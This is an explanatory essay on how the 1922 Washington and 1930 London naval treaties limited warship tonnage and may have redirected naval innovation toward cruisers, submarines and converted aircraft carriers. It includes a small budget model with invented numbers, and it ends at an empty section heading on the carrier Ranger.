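# How the Washington and London Naval Treaties Redirected Military Innovation

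## What the treaties limited and how they counted

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the navies of the main victors of the First World War. The United States, Britain and Japan first capped their battleships and aircraft carriers, then most of their other warships. France and Italy accepted some of these limits. The limits expired at the end of 1936, just under five years before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

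Historians have long disagreed about how the limits affected those navies. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought they had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless. In 2010 the historian Roger Dingman summarised a more recent view for the U.S. Naval Institute, that treaty limits and tight budgets together made American admirals more inventive. On this view, they redesigned their carriers and submarines and rethought how to cross the Pacific without fortified bases on the way. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which ships the treaties capped, which they left alone, and how the parties defined a ton.

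### The ships and the race

In 1921 most admirals still ranked navies by their battleships. These ships displaced 20,000 tons or more, carried heavy armour and guns of 12 to 16 inches in bore, and were meant to destroy the enemy's battleships in one great action. Battlecruisers had guns of the same size but carried less armour so that they could go faster. Naval officers called both types capital ships. Cruisers were smaller and cheaper; they scouted for the battle fleet, patrolled trade routes and hunted enemy raiders. Destroyers screened the big ships and attacked with torpedoes. Aircraft carriers were barely established as a type. The few in service launched aircraft to scout and to observe where the battleships' shells fell, and the 1922 treaty classed all existing carriers, finished or under construction, as "experimental".

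The war had raised doubts about this ranking, but governments kept ordering battleships. The only big battle between the main fleets, off Jutland in 1916, was not decisive, while German submarines devastated Britain's merchant shipping. Colonel Billy Mitchell of the US Army Air Service was insisting that bombers could sink battleships.

The United States, Japan and Britain were planning new warships in response to one another. The American programme of 1916 called for ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Britain had completed the 41,200-ton battlecruiser *Hood* and planned four more ships, which the Americans called "new Hoods". Britain would once have outbuilt its rivals, as it had Germany before 1914, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing notes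 in *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018).

Nobody could comfortably pay for all this. By November 1921 the United States had spent more than $330 million on fifteen unfinished capital ships. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, ordered the navy's new political head, Lord Lee, to cut spending. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, quotes him as saying that, if necessary, the Sea Lords, the navy's senior admirals, must "be told to go to hell". Both houses of the U.S. Congress had passed a resolution for an arms conference, and President Warren Harding, after some resistance, called one.

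### Hughes's plan and what became of it

The Washington conference opened on 12 November 1921. Only the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy negotiated over ships, while Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal came for talks on the Far East. The US Navy's General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, wanted to let the American and British battle fleets grow to a million tons each and the Japanese to 600,000, according to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991). Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State, rejected this advice and proposed that the powers stop building at once, at roughly half those levels.

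Hughes gave the plan in his opening speech, which the Senate printed with the full proposal as Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He argued that governments could only end a building race, not regulate it, because "one program inevitably leads to another". He proposed that nobody build a new capital ship for at least ten years, and he named the ships each country would scrap. The United States would scrap all fifteen capital ships it was building and fifteen older ones, a total of 845,740 tons according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. Britain would give up 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928, including a few ships they had not yet laid down. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, called the proposals "bold and statesmanlike".

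Hughes's naval experts told him that he could compare navies by their capital-ship tonnage, with smaller ships in proportion. His plan therefore capped the tonnage of nearly all warships. The United States and Britain could each have up to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 90,000 of submarines and 80,000 of carriers, and Japan could have three-fifths of each figure. Hughes exempted naval aircraft because he thought a limit was impracticable when navies could so easily adapt commercial types.

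The capital-ship terms survived three months of bargaining almost intact. Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of American strength to win in the western Pacific, but Hughes offered 60. American code-breakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which confirmed press reports of what Japan would want in exchange for the lower figure. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister leading the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent in return for a freeze on new fortifications and bases across much of the Pacific.

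Katō also saved the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed her among the unfinished ships, but she had just entered service, and Japanese schoolchildren had helped pay for her. To balance her, the Americans completed two more battleships and Britain won the right to build two new ones. The long-term ceilings rose a little. The Spectator (1921) reported them that November as 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, and they rose to 525,000 and 315,000.

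The conference was much less successful at capping smaller ships. Britain said it needed some 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have, and the delegates gave up on setting any total for cruisers and destroyers. They set no total for submarines either, after France led the resistance to a British attempt to abolish them. The only remaining limit was a maximum size for each ship, which the negotiators took from Britain's existing *Hawkins* class of cruisers. Carriers kept their cap, though the American and British allowance rose from 80,000 tons to 135,000. Nobody had planned to steer navies toward cruisers and submarines by leaving their totals unlimited, and Hughes had tried to cap both.

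### The limits of 1922

The five powers signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922. The full text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), contains two kinds of limit. A quantitative limit caps a navy's total tonnage, or its number of ships, in a class. A qualitative limit caps the size or gun calibre of each ship. Either kind alone leaves a loophole. A navy limited only in total tonnage can use it on a few very large ships, and a navy limited only in ship size can build as many ships as it can afford.

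The Washington Treaty limited both the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships and the size and guns of each ship. The totals were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Dividing the totals by 35,000 gives fifteen full-sized battleships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. However, the totals were ceilings for replacement ships, and the fleets of 1922 differed from them. Each navy kept a list of named ships, and the British list came to 580,450 tons, which would fall to 558,950 once two new battleships had replaced four old ones.

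Carriers also had limits on total tonnage and on individual ships. The United States and Britain could have 135,000 tons each, Japan 81,000, and France and Italy 60,000 each. A single carrier could displace no more than 27,000 tons, except that each navy could have two larger ones and could convert them from capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap. No carrier could mount a gun larger than 8 inches. Ships of 10,000 tons or less were not defined as carriers, so their tonnage did not count toward the total.

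All other warships were subject only to the qualitative limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The treaty defined any new ship that exceeded either figure as a capital ship, which brought it under the ban on new capital ships. Navies could build any number of ships within these limits. Transports and supply ships not built for combat could exceed 10,000 tons. The treaty did not restrict the number or performance of aircraft or torpedoes.

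The building holiday ran for ten years from 12 November 1921. Britain's two new battleships were exempt, and France and Italy could begin some replacements in 1927, 1929 and 1931. Outside these exceptions, a navy could replace a capital ship only when the ship was twenty years old. It could rebuild an old one only to protect it against air and submarine attack, and could add no more than 3,000 tons. The parties also promised to tell one another the keel date, tonnage and main dimensions of each new capital ship and carrier. They provided for no inspections, so a navy could check another's figures only by its own means.

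The drafters expected technology to advance, so Article XXI required the United States to call a conference of all five powers eight years after the treaty came into force, to consider what changes "possible technical and scientific developments" had made necessary. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so the conference was due in 1931. The treaty would remain in force until at least the end of 1936, and after that until two years after any party gave notice to leave.

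### What counted as a ton

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. That weight changes daily as the crew uses fuel and stores, so the parties had to agree on how full a ship should be when applying a limit in tons. They chose standard displacement, measured in tons of 2,240 pounds. This was the weight of the ship complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with its guns, ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

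According to Naval Gazing, the Americans wanted fuel left out because their ships had to be able to fight across the Pacific (Manila is nearly 5,000 nautical miles from Hawaii), while Italian ships could stay in the Mediterranean. The obvious alternative, weighing each ship with a fixed fraction of its fuel and stores on board, would have penalized American ships for the extra fuel they needed.

The 10,000-ton limit excluded fuel, so designers could use the full amount for hull, engines, armour and guns, however much oil a ship carried. If fuel had counted, an Italian cruiser that needed, say, 1,000 tons of oil for the Mediterranean would have had 9,000 tons left, while an American cruiser that needed 2,500 tons for the Pacific would have had only 7,500. Longer range still used some of the American ship's allowance, because bigger tanks needed a bigger hull and the extra steel counted. The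 amounts of fuel were large. The American cruiser *Pensacola*, commissioned around the end of the decade, displaced about 9,100 tons in the standard condition and 11,500 fully loaded.

Standard displacement was a looser common measure than it looks. It assumed full magazines and empty fuel tanks, a condition in which no ship goes to sea, so each navy had to calculate the figure for itself. In January 1931 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked the British Admiralty how it did this. According to the replies in Hansard (1931), the Admiralty allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, a usual number of rounds for each gun, and provisions for a period that experience had shown to be enough. It did not know what other navies allowed for any of these.

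Ships that were already complete in 1922 raised a bigger difficulty, because they kept whatever tonnage their own country had given them. Britain had used its own measure, "legend" tons. Braisted writes that at Geneva in 1927 the British disclosed that their capital ships came to some 604,000 standard tons, which put the three battle fleets closer to 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 that the Americans had aimed at. This shocked the American delegation, but perhaps it should not have, because a newspaper report of December 1921, in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, had already put the twenty ships that Britain would end up with at 582,050 tons, against the treaty's 558,950.

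### Geneva, 1927

By 1927 the British Empire was building thirteen cruisers of the maximum size, with 8-inch guns. Japan was building or planning eight. Congress had authorised eight in 1924, but the US Navy had laid down only two. President Calvin Coolidge hoped to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and delegates of the three powers met at Geneva on 20 June. France and Italy did not take part.

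The British and Americans wanted different kinds of cruiser fleets. The US Navy had few overseas bases, so it wanted large, long-range ships with 8-inch guns, and it proposed a single limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons on each country's cruisers. Britain had bases worldwide and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, with strict limits on the heaviest type. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the American naval delegate, established that this would come to about 600,000 tons, double what the General Board had recommended. The Americans would go no higher than 400,000. Lord Cecil of the British delegation became so abusive towards Jones that Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, threatened to leave. The conference broke up on 4 August without an agreement.

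Dingman fairly puts some of the blame on the political leaders, none of whom had staked any prestige on success. But a single cruiser total would have been hard to settle in any case, because the same tonnage that met American needs would have left the British with too few ships. After the failure, Congress turned to building, and by February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, 23 of them with 8-inch guns.

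In April 1929 Gibson opened the way back to negotiation by proposing that cruiser tons should not all count equally. His formula, called the "yardstick", would weigh each ship by its size, age and guns. Jones tried to put numbers on it. He rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because sailors could load the smaller weapon by hand and fire it faster, and he thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60 per cent of a new one. The General Board said 50 per cent, and still trusted plain tonnage more than any formula.

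### The London treaty of 1930

The stock-market crash of October 1929 made governments more eager to save money on ships, and the five powers met in London in January 1930, a year before the Washington review was due. On 22 April they signed a treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. It extended the building holiday to the end of 1936, except for replacements that France and Italy had been allowed to begin in 1927 and 1929. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to dispose of nine more capital ships between them, by scrapping them or stripping them down for training or target use. That left them with fifteen, fifteen and nine respectively, the numbers that the Washington ceilings had implied. The treaty also changed the definition of a carrier so that small ones counted.

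Part III was the treaty's main addition. For each class of ship whose total tonnage had not been limited in 1922, it set a maximum for the United States, Britain and Japan that their completed ships were not to exceed on 31 December 1936.

| Class | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 (at most 18 ships) | 146,800 (at most 15 ships) | 108,400 (at most 12 ships) |
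| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The split between heavy and light cruisers settled the quarrel of 1927. The Americans could have more heavy ships and the British more light ones, within overall cruiser totals that differed by only 15,500 tons. A trace of the yardstick survived in Article 18. For each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers, the United States could instead build 15,166 tons of light cruisers, so the negotiators in effect valued a ton of heavy cruiser at about one and a half tons of light.

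The treaty also set qualitative limits for the smaller classes. A destroyer could not exceed 1,850 tons or carry a gun above 5.1 inches, and nearly all submarines were limited to 2,000 tons. Surface warships of 600 tons or less were exempt from all limits, as were somewhat larger ones that were slow, lightly armed and without torpedoes.

Japan had come to London seeking 70 per cent of American strength in all these classes. It received 69.75 per cent overall, with full parity in submarines but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, the ships its admirals cared about most. David Reed, an American senator, and Matsudaira Tsuneo, a Japanese diplomat, softened the cruiser limit by delaying American construction. The United States would finish only fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935 and the last three between 1936 and 1938, so Japan would temporarily have 72 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength.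 Admiral Katō Kanji, the Japanese navy's chief of staff, fought the compromise hard but lost. His faction then forced the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy, which did much to end the treaty system a few years later.

The Washington limits on capital ships, carriers and the size of other warships bound France and Italy until the end of 1936. Both countries also signed the London treaty, but Part III, which set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, applied only to the United States, Britain and Japan. Because those totals did not cover France and Italy, Part III included an escalator clause that let a party exceed its totals, after giving notice, if an outside power's building threatened its security. The rest of the treaty, including the longer capital-ship holiday, the new carrier definition and the size limits on submarines, would bind France and Italy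 only once each had ratified it. Neither did so when the other three powers deposited their ratifications on 27 October 1930.

### Dates, 1921 to 1936

- **12 November 1921:** Hughes presents the American plan, and the ten-year holiday counts from this day.
- **6 February 1922:** The five powers sign the Washington treaty.
- **17 August 1923:** The treaty comes into force.
- **20 June to 4 August 1927:** The Geneva conference meets and fails.
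- **22 April 1930:** The five powers sign the London treaty.
- **29 December 1934:** Japan gives two years' notice that it will leave the Washington treaty.
- **15 January 1936:** Japan, which has demanded parity with the United States and Britain, walks out of a second conference in London.
- **25 March 1936:** The United States, Britain and France sign a new London treaty, with its text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, that drops all totals and keeps only limits on single ships, such as 35,000 tons for a battleship and 23,000 for a carrier, plus four months' notice before a navy lays a keel. Its 14-inch limit on battleship guns is to rise to 16 inches if any Washington signatory has not accepted it by April 1937.
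- **31 December 1936:** The Washington treaty and the London treaty of 1930 lapse, apart from London's rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships, which have no end date.

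## What it means for an arms limit to redirect innovation

Matthew Costlow argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (2022) that a limit on one kind of weapon shifts the competition to others. The naval treaties shifted it from battleships to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. He quotes as a mistake Hughes's statement at Washington that the treaty "ends, absolutely ends, the race in the competition of naval armaments". Later writers on arms control have mostly disagreed with Hughes.

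The idea is much older than Costlow's essay. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anyone, but close certain areas to competition "and thereby direct that competition into other channels". Hedley Bull, an early theorist of arms control, said the 1922 treaty had "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines" (quoted in Gray's *The Urge to Compete*, 1974). Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) goes further and calls the building holiday a fiction, because construction moved to heavy cruisers and submarines.

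None of these lists includes aircraft carriers, and Costlow counts them among the treaty-limited ships that Britain and Japan turned away from. Because carriers had their own cap, the claim that the treaties pushed navies toward them needs a different explanation.

### Redirection and four other outcomes

A limit on one weapon redirects effort if it causes a navy to put more effort into another weapon or method than it otherwise would have. Effort includes money, shipyard space, designers' time and officers' attention. What would have happened without the limit may be very different from what happened the year before. If a navy doubled its spending on cruisers after 1922 but would have doubled it anyway, the treaty did not redirect that money.

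Four other outcomes are easy to confuse with redirection:

- **Halt:** Work on the limited weapon stops for good, and nothing takes its place.
- **Delay:** The navy builds the same weapon later. On paper the building holiday was a delay, because the treaty included a timetable for each navy to replace its old battleships with new ones.
- **Saving:** The money leaves the navy. President Harding asked for this in his address opening the conference, when he said that people wanted their statesmen to "turn the expenditures for destruction into means of construction".
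- **Lawful evasion:** The navy uses a gap or exemption in the text to get much of what the limit was meant to deny it. An example would be a carrier of just under 10,000 tons, which did not count toward the carrier total until 1930. Here the effort stays with the limited weapon.

One decision can have several of these results. A government that cancels a battleship may return half the money to taxpayers and spend the other half on submarines.

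Governments can redirect innovation deliberately. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes governments that negotiate limits to gain an advantage, for example by moving a rivalry from numbers to quality, where they expect to do better. Huntington recommended limits on numbers because he thought that races in quality were less likely to end in war. At Washington, however, the delegates left cruisers and submarines without a total limit only because they could not agree on one.

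### Buying more and fighting differently

Huntington argues that a state can increase its military power by expanding the forces it has or by innovating, by which he means replacing them with new and more effective ones. Naval innovation needs a stricter test, because a navy can own a new ship for years without knowing how to use it. By that test, an innovation is a new way of fighting that works. It requires equipment, a method of using it, crews who have practised the method, and some evidence from exercises or war that it succeeds.

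A navy innovates if it learns to refuel its existing cruisers at sea and can then fight thousands of miles from a base, even if it buys no new warships. If it orders ten more cruisers to scout for its battleships, a job cruisers already do, it only enlarges its fleet.

Spending figures are therefore a poor guide to innovation. Huntington points out that British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden battleships. It fell again, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, between 1903–04 and 1908–09, when Britain introduced the *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete. In both periods the navy paid for new types of ship largely by spending less on older ones. The navies of the 1920s could in principle also have innovated on shrinking budgets, and a rise in cruiser spending would not prove that they did innovate.

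### Where blocked effort can go

The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States left navies five main ways to use the money, steel and people they could no longer put into new battleships.

Article IX allowed each navy to convert two of the blocked hulls into large carriers, of up to 33,000 tons apiece, "in order to effect economy". The stated purpose was to save money, and the article does not mention better carriers.

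A navy could also build up to its allowance, the total tonnage that the treaty permitted it in a class of ship. It could start on carriers at once, because the treaty counted existing carriers as experimental and let navies replace them at any age.

Navies could also build up to a ceiling, the maximum for a single ship, which for cruisers was 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Admirals can cite an allowance when they ask for money, and designers can treat a ceiling as a specification, but neither limit obliges a government to build anything.

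A navy could move into ship classes with no limit on total tonnage, such as submarines and destroyers, or into weapons the treaty did not cover, such as aircraft and torpedoes.

Finally, a navy could improve the battleships it kept. The treaty directed this work by allowing extra weight only for protection against air and submarine attack. The three largest navies could not thicken side armour or fit bigger guns, except for work already begun on the British battlecruiser *Renown*.

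Huntington expected limits on numbers to push rivals toward quality, and limits on quality to push them toward numbers. The treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, so by his rule it should have produced more cruisers rather than better ones. However, Stephen Roskill, a historian of the Royal Navy quoted by Costlow, concluded that the treaty had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers. The two views can both be right, because the treaty's limits were taken from the large *Hawkins* class and left most cruisers a good deal of room to grow.

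### A model with invented numbers

How much effort goes into each of these routes depends partly on who controls the money. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a navy has $100 million a year to divide among battleships, cruisers and aircraft. The more it already spends on a weapon, the less another million adds. To be exact, let the value of the next million be a fixed weight divided by the number of millions already spent, with weights of 6 for battleships, 3 for cruisers and 1 for aircraft. The navy does best when the next million is worth the same everywhere, because otherwise it could gain by moving money from one weapon to another. That happens when it spends 60 on battleships, 30 on cruisers and 10 on aircraft:

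6/60 = 3/30 = 1/10 = 0.1

Now a treaty caps battleship spending at $20 million, which frees $40 million. If the legislature leaves the budget at $100 million, the navy has $80 million for cruisers and aircraft. It divides this three to one, in line with the weights, and spends twice as much on each as before. If the legislature cuts the budget by the full $40 million, the navy has $40 million to divide three to one, and each gets what it had before the treaty.

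| Case ($ million a year) | Battleships | Cruisers | Aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Cap, budget unchanged | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Cap, legislature takes back half the saving | 20 | 45 | 15 | 80 |
| Cap, legislature takes back all of it | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Cap, legislature cuts $50 million | 20 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 50 |

The cap is the same in the last four rows. It redirects money when the budget stays the same, only saves money when the legislature cuts the budget by exactly the amount the cap freed, and leaves less money for the permitted weapons when the legislature cuts more than that. Something similar to the bottom row may have happened in Britain. Costlow quotes a study by the naval historian Geoffrey Till, who found that the treaty made politicians expect further reductions, so the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers or aircraft.

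The cap might also have no effect. With a budget of only $33 million, the navy would spend about $20 million on battleships even without the cap.

Even if the budget stays the same, the navy is worse off by its own valuation. Shifting the money loses 6 × ln(60/20), or about 6.6 units of value, on battleships and gains (3 + 1) × ln 2, or about 2.8, on cruisers and aircraft. We would have to add an assumption to the model to argue that a limit left a navy better at fighting. Perhaps the admirals gave aircraft too little weight, or perhaps practice with the permitted weapons made those weapons more useful.

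The model also assumes that the weights stay the same, but a cap on battleships could change them. Hughes's naval experts assumed that a navy needed smaller ships in proportion to its capital ships. If so, a navy with fewer battleships would need fewer cruisers to scout for them, and some of the freed money would have no obvious use. Japanese officers, however, intended their heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships, according to Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy whom Costlow quotes. In that case, each cruiser would be worth more once the treaty had capped the battle fleet.

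### Four premises

The claim that the treaties redirected innovation depends on four premises:

1. The navies would have built the ships that the treaties banned.
2. The treaties stopped them.
3. The effort this freed went into permitted weapons.
4. That effort produced new ways of fighting that worked.

Some evidence suggests that governments had already decided to drop the banned ships, which would refute the first premise. Costlow argues in another of his lessons that arms control usually ratifies decisions that states have already made. In 1919 the British government told its armed services to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. When Katō Tomosaburō, the architect of Japan's eight-eight fleet, heard of the American invitation, he said that "there was no chance of building" it and that he wanted to scrap the plan. But some of the unfinished American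 ships were already 60 to more than 80 per cent complete, as Hughes told the conference in his opening speech. Congress seems much less likely to have abandoned those than Japan was to abandon ships it had not begun. The premise matters just as much to critics such as Morison, since a ban cannot weaken a fleet if nobody would have paid for the ships.

Costlow's two lessons are also in tension. If the treaty only confirmed what governments had already decided, it freed little money to shift into cruisers. One way to reconcile the lessons is to consider the treaty's effect on spending separately from its effect on ship design. No government had decided before the conference that its next cruisers should displace 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. A ceiling could therefore change cruiser designs even if the treaty freed no money.

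The second premise, that the treaties stopped construction, would be false if navies had secretly built battleships during the holiday, or had built ships that did the same job under another name. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) puts the agreed cuts at 66 capital ships scrapped or cancelled by the three main powers. That total includes old ships near the end of their lives, so it overstates how much new construction the treaty prevented.

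Budgets are the best test of whether the freed effort went into permitted weapons. If naval spending fell by as much as the cancelled battleships would have cost, the money was saved rather than redirected. Maurer and Maurer quote Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, telling parliament that, thanks to the conference, "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus for the future". The US Congress did not even fund all the ships that the treaties allowed. Arms Control Wonk notes that American building plans in 1936 did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to London in 1930, later wrote that Congress and the President, not the treaty, had prevented construction.

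As evidence of redirection, Bull writes that all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the maximum size within two years of the treaty. This is good evidence that they built up to the size limit, but it does not show how many cruisers they would have built without the treaty. Huntington notes that Britain justified its cruiser numbers by the needs of the empire, but set its battleship numbers by what its rivals had. British demand for cruisers would therefore probably have been high even without a cap on battleships.

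The premise about new ways of fighting would be false if the extra effort produced only more ships of familiar kinds, if the new methods failed in exercises or battle, or if navies had already worked them out before 1922. Asada writes that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design under the treaties, with ships that were faster, longer-ranged and more heavily gunned than the American ones. These better cruisers would show innovation only if the Japanese navy had also found a way to use them that gave it a chance in battles it would otherwise have lost.

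## Aircraft carriers: converted hulls and the tonnage that remained

The 1922 treaty could have encouraged navies to build carriers in two ways. It let them finish condemned capital ships as carriers, and it gave each navy a carrier allowance well above the tonnage it then had. The treaty capped carriers as well as battleships, so it could not have pushed navies toward carriers simply by leaving them unrestricted, as it did with submarines.

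### Article IX

According to Naval Gazing, everyone at Washington could see that carriers would outgrow the 10,000-ton limit on smaller warships, so the negotiators wrote separate rules for them. Each carrier was normally limited to 27,000 tons, but Article IX, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, let each navy build two of up to 33,000 tons if it stayed within its total carrier tonnage. To save money, it could convert these two from capital ships, finished or unfinished, that it would otherwise have to scrap.

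That permission mattered because Article XIII barred navies from turning ships on the scrapping list back into warships, except under Article IX.

The negotiators also worried that a country would build a battleship with a flight deck and call it a carrier, so they limited an ordinary carrier to ten guns of more than 6 inches and each of the two large ships to eight.

Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the US Navy, had proposed the exception for large ships, and it suited the richest navies best. Two carriers of 33,000 tons would use up 49 per cent of the American or British allowance and 81 per cent of Japan's. France and Italy could not have built two at full size, because 66,000 tons was more than either country's whole allowance.

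### *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

American officers had considered converting battlecruisers into carriers before the conference met. The General Board asked for large, fast carriers as early as 1918, according to *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3* on the blog Warship Projects. Congress refused to fund any in the 1920 and 1921 budgets, but the navy's designers kept drawing them. Shipscribe's *Aircraft Carrier Preliminary Design Drawings* reproduces five plans for new carriers from November 1920 to September 1921, ranging from 25,500 tons to a 39,000-ton ship with a speed of 34 knots. These hulls were close in size and shape to the six *Lexington*-class battlecruisers the navy was then starting to build, and the Board wanted the carrier design adapted to fit them. Conversion plans were under way by the summer of 1921, months before Hughes's speech.

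On 17 February 1922, eleven days after the Washington Treaty was signed, the Board issued its requirements for the conversion. The resulting plan, in Shipscribe's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* (2008), shows a ship of 38,830 tons by the navy's usual measure, which included some fuel, or 33,000 tons by the treaty's measure. It was almost exactly as big as the new carrier the designers had drawn the previous September.

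The navy estimated that a new carrier of this kind would cost $27.1 million, and that finishing a battlecruiser as a carrier would cost $22.4 million. Including the $6.7 million already spent on each hull, the converted ship would cost more in total, at $29.1 million. But that $6.7 million had been spent whichever option was chosen, so for a government deciding in 1922, conversion saved $4.7 million a ship. The converted ship would be half a knot slower than a new one and have 16 per cent less hangar space, but it would have better protection against torpedoes and more room for bombs.

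Congress agreed to the conversions that July. The navy chose *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the two hulls closest to completion, and commissioned both in 1927. Each could make 34 knots and had been designed for 78 aircraft. Each weighed about 36,000 tons, more than the 33,000 the treaty allowed for conversions, and the navy justified the excess by a disputed reading of another clause.

No other ships support the case for redirection as well as Lexington and Saratoga. The treaty stopped a class of battlecruisers that the United States was already building, and Congress, which had twice refused to fund new carriers, then paid for two of the largest in the world. The treaty had changed the choice before Congress, which could now save two expensive hulls from being scrapped by paying for carriers. It did not give the navy the idea for the ships, and it had little effect on their design.

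### The other conversions

Japan also used Article IX to convert ships that the treaty would otherwise have required it to scrap. It first chose two unfinished battlecruisers, *Amagi* and *Akagi*, but on 1 September 1923 the great Kantō earthquake wrecked *Amagi* in her building yard at Yokosuka. The navy replaced her with *Kaga*, a battleship hull awaiting scrapping, which was slower but already afloat.

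The rest of the decade's conversions fit the claim less well.

| Carrier | Navy | Begun as | Completed as a carrier | Did the treaty condemn the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Langley* | United States | Collier (coal ship) | 1922 | No |
| *Eagle* | Britain | Battleship for Chile | 1924 | No |
| *Furious* | Britain | Large light cruiser | 1925 | No |
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | United States | Battlecruisers | 1927 | Yes |
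| *Akagi* | Japan | Battlecruiser | 1927 | Yes |
| *Béarn* | France | Battleship | 1927 | Not by name |
| *Kaga* | Japan | Battleship | 1928 | Yes |
| *Courageous*, *Glorious* | Britain | Large light cruisers | 1928, 1930 | No |

Only four of the ten carriers came from hulls that the treaty had condemned. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history written for the US Navy, also attributes *Eagle*'s conversion to the treaty, but Britain had bought her from Chile in 1918 to convert her into a carrier.

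It is hard to argue that the treaty took a battleship away from the French navy in the case of *Béarn*. France had stopped work on her and her sisters during the First World War and had not resumed building them as battleships. Article II ordered the United States, Britain and Japan to dispose of their surplus capital ships, but France was bound only by the general promise in Article III to abandon its building programme. *Béarn* was also a poor carrier. *Carrier Evolution IV* (MacDonald, 1962), part of a US Navy magazine's history of the type, gives her top speed as 21.5 knots, too slow for most fleet work, and she spent most of her useful service in the Second World War ferrying aircraft.

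The conversions of *Courageous* and *Glorious* are even harder to credit to the treaty. Britain had completed both during the war as "large light cruisers", very fast ships with four 15-inch guns and thin armour. They were not among the 22 capital ships that the treaty allowed Britain to keep, but Britain did not have to scrap them either. As carriers they displaced about 22,500 tons each, so they needed neither the 33,000-ton exception nor the permission to reuse condemned hulls. They were of little use in a battle line, and the Royal Navy already had an example to follow in their near-sister *Furious*, from which it had been flying aircraft since 1917.

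The treaty could have redirected effort to carriers indirectly, through the budget. Britain had planned four huge battlecruisers, and if it had still had to pay for them, the Admiralty might have left *Courageous* and *Glorious* unconverted. This explanation requires the navy to have kept the money saved on the battlecruisers, and Till's finding that the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers or aircraft suggests that it did not.

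### Dividing 69,000 tons

With *Lexington* and *Saratoga* on its books at 33,000 tons each, the US Navy could work out what it had left:

135,000 − 66,000 = 69,000 tons

*Langley* did not count toward the tonnage total because she was an experimental ship, and she was too slow to work with the fleet. This left the navy "with but two carriers" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1928).

In 1927 the General Board proposed using the remaining 69,000 tons for five carriers of equal size, one to be built each year. This set the design size at 13,800 tons.

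Some officers had better reasons for wanting small carriers. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, argued from British and Japanese experience that small carriers could keep more aircraft flying than the same tonnage of big ones. In a study that year, Lieutenant Commander Bruce Leighton, an aide to the Secretary of the Navy, suggested using them to hunt submarines, scout and attack shore bases as well as to protect the battle line. *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989) describes how the Curtiss F8C, a small fighter that could dive-bomb, also made a small carrier seem worth having. In trials, dive-bombing pilots hit the target 67 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for bombers in level flight.

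President Coolidge approved the five-ship plan on the last day of 1927. In February 1929 Congress authorised one ship and refused the rest for years.

### What *Ranger* lacked

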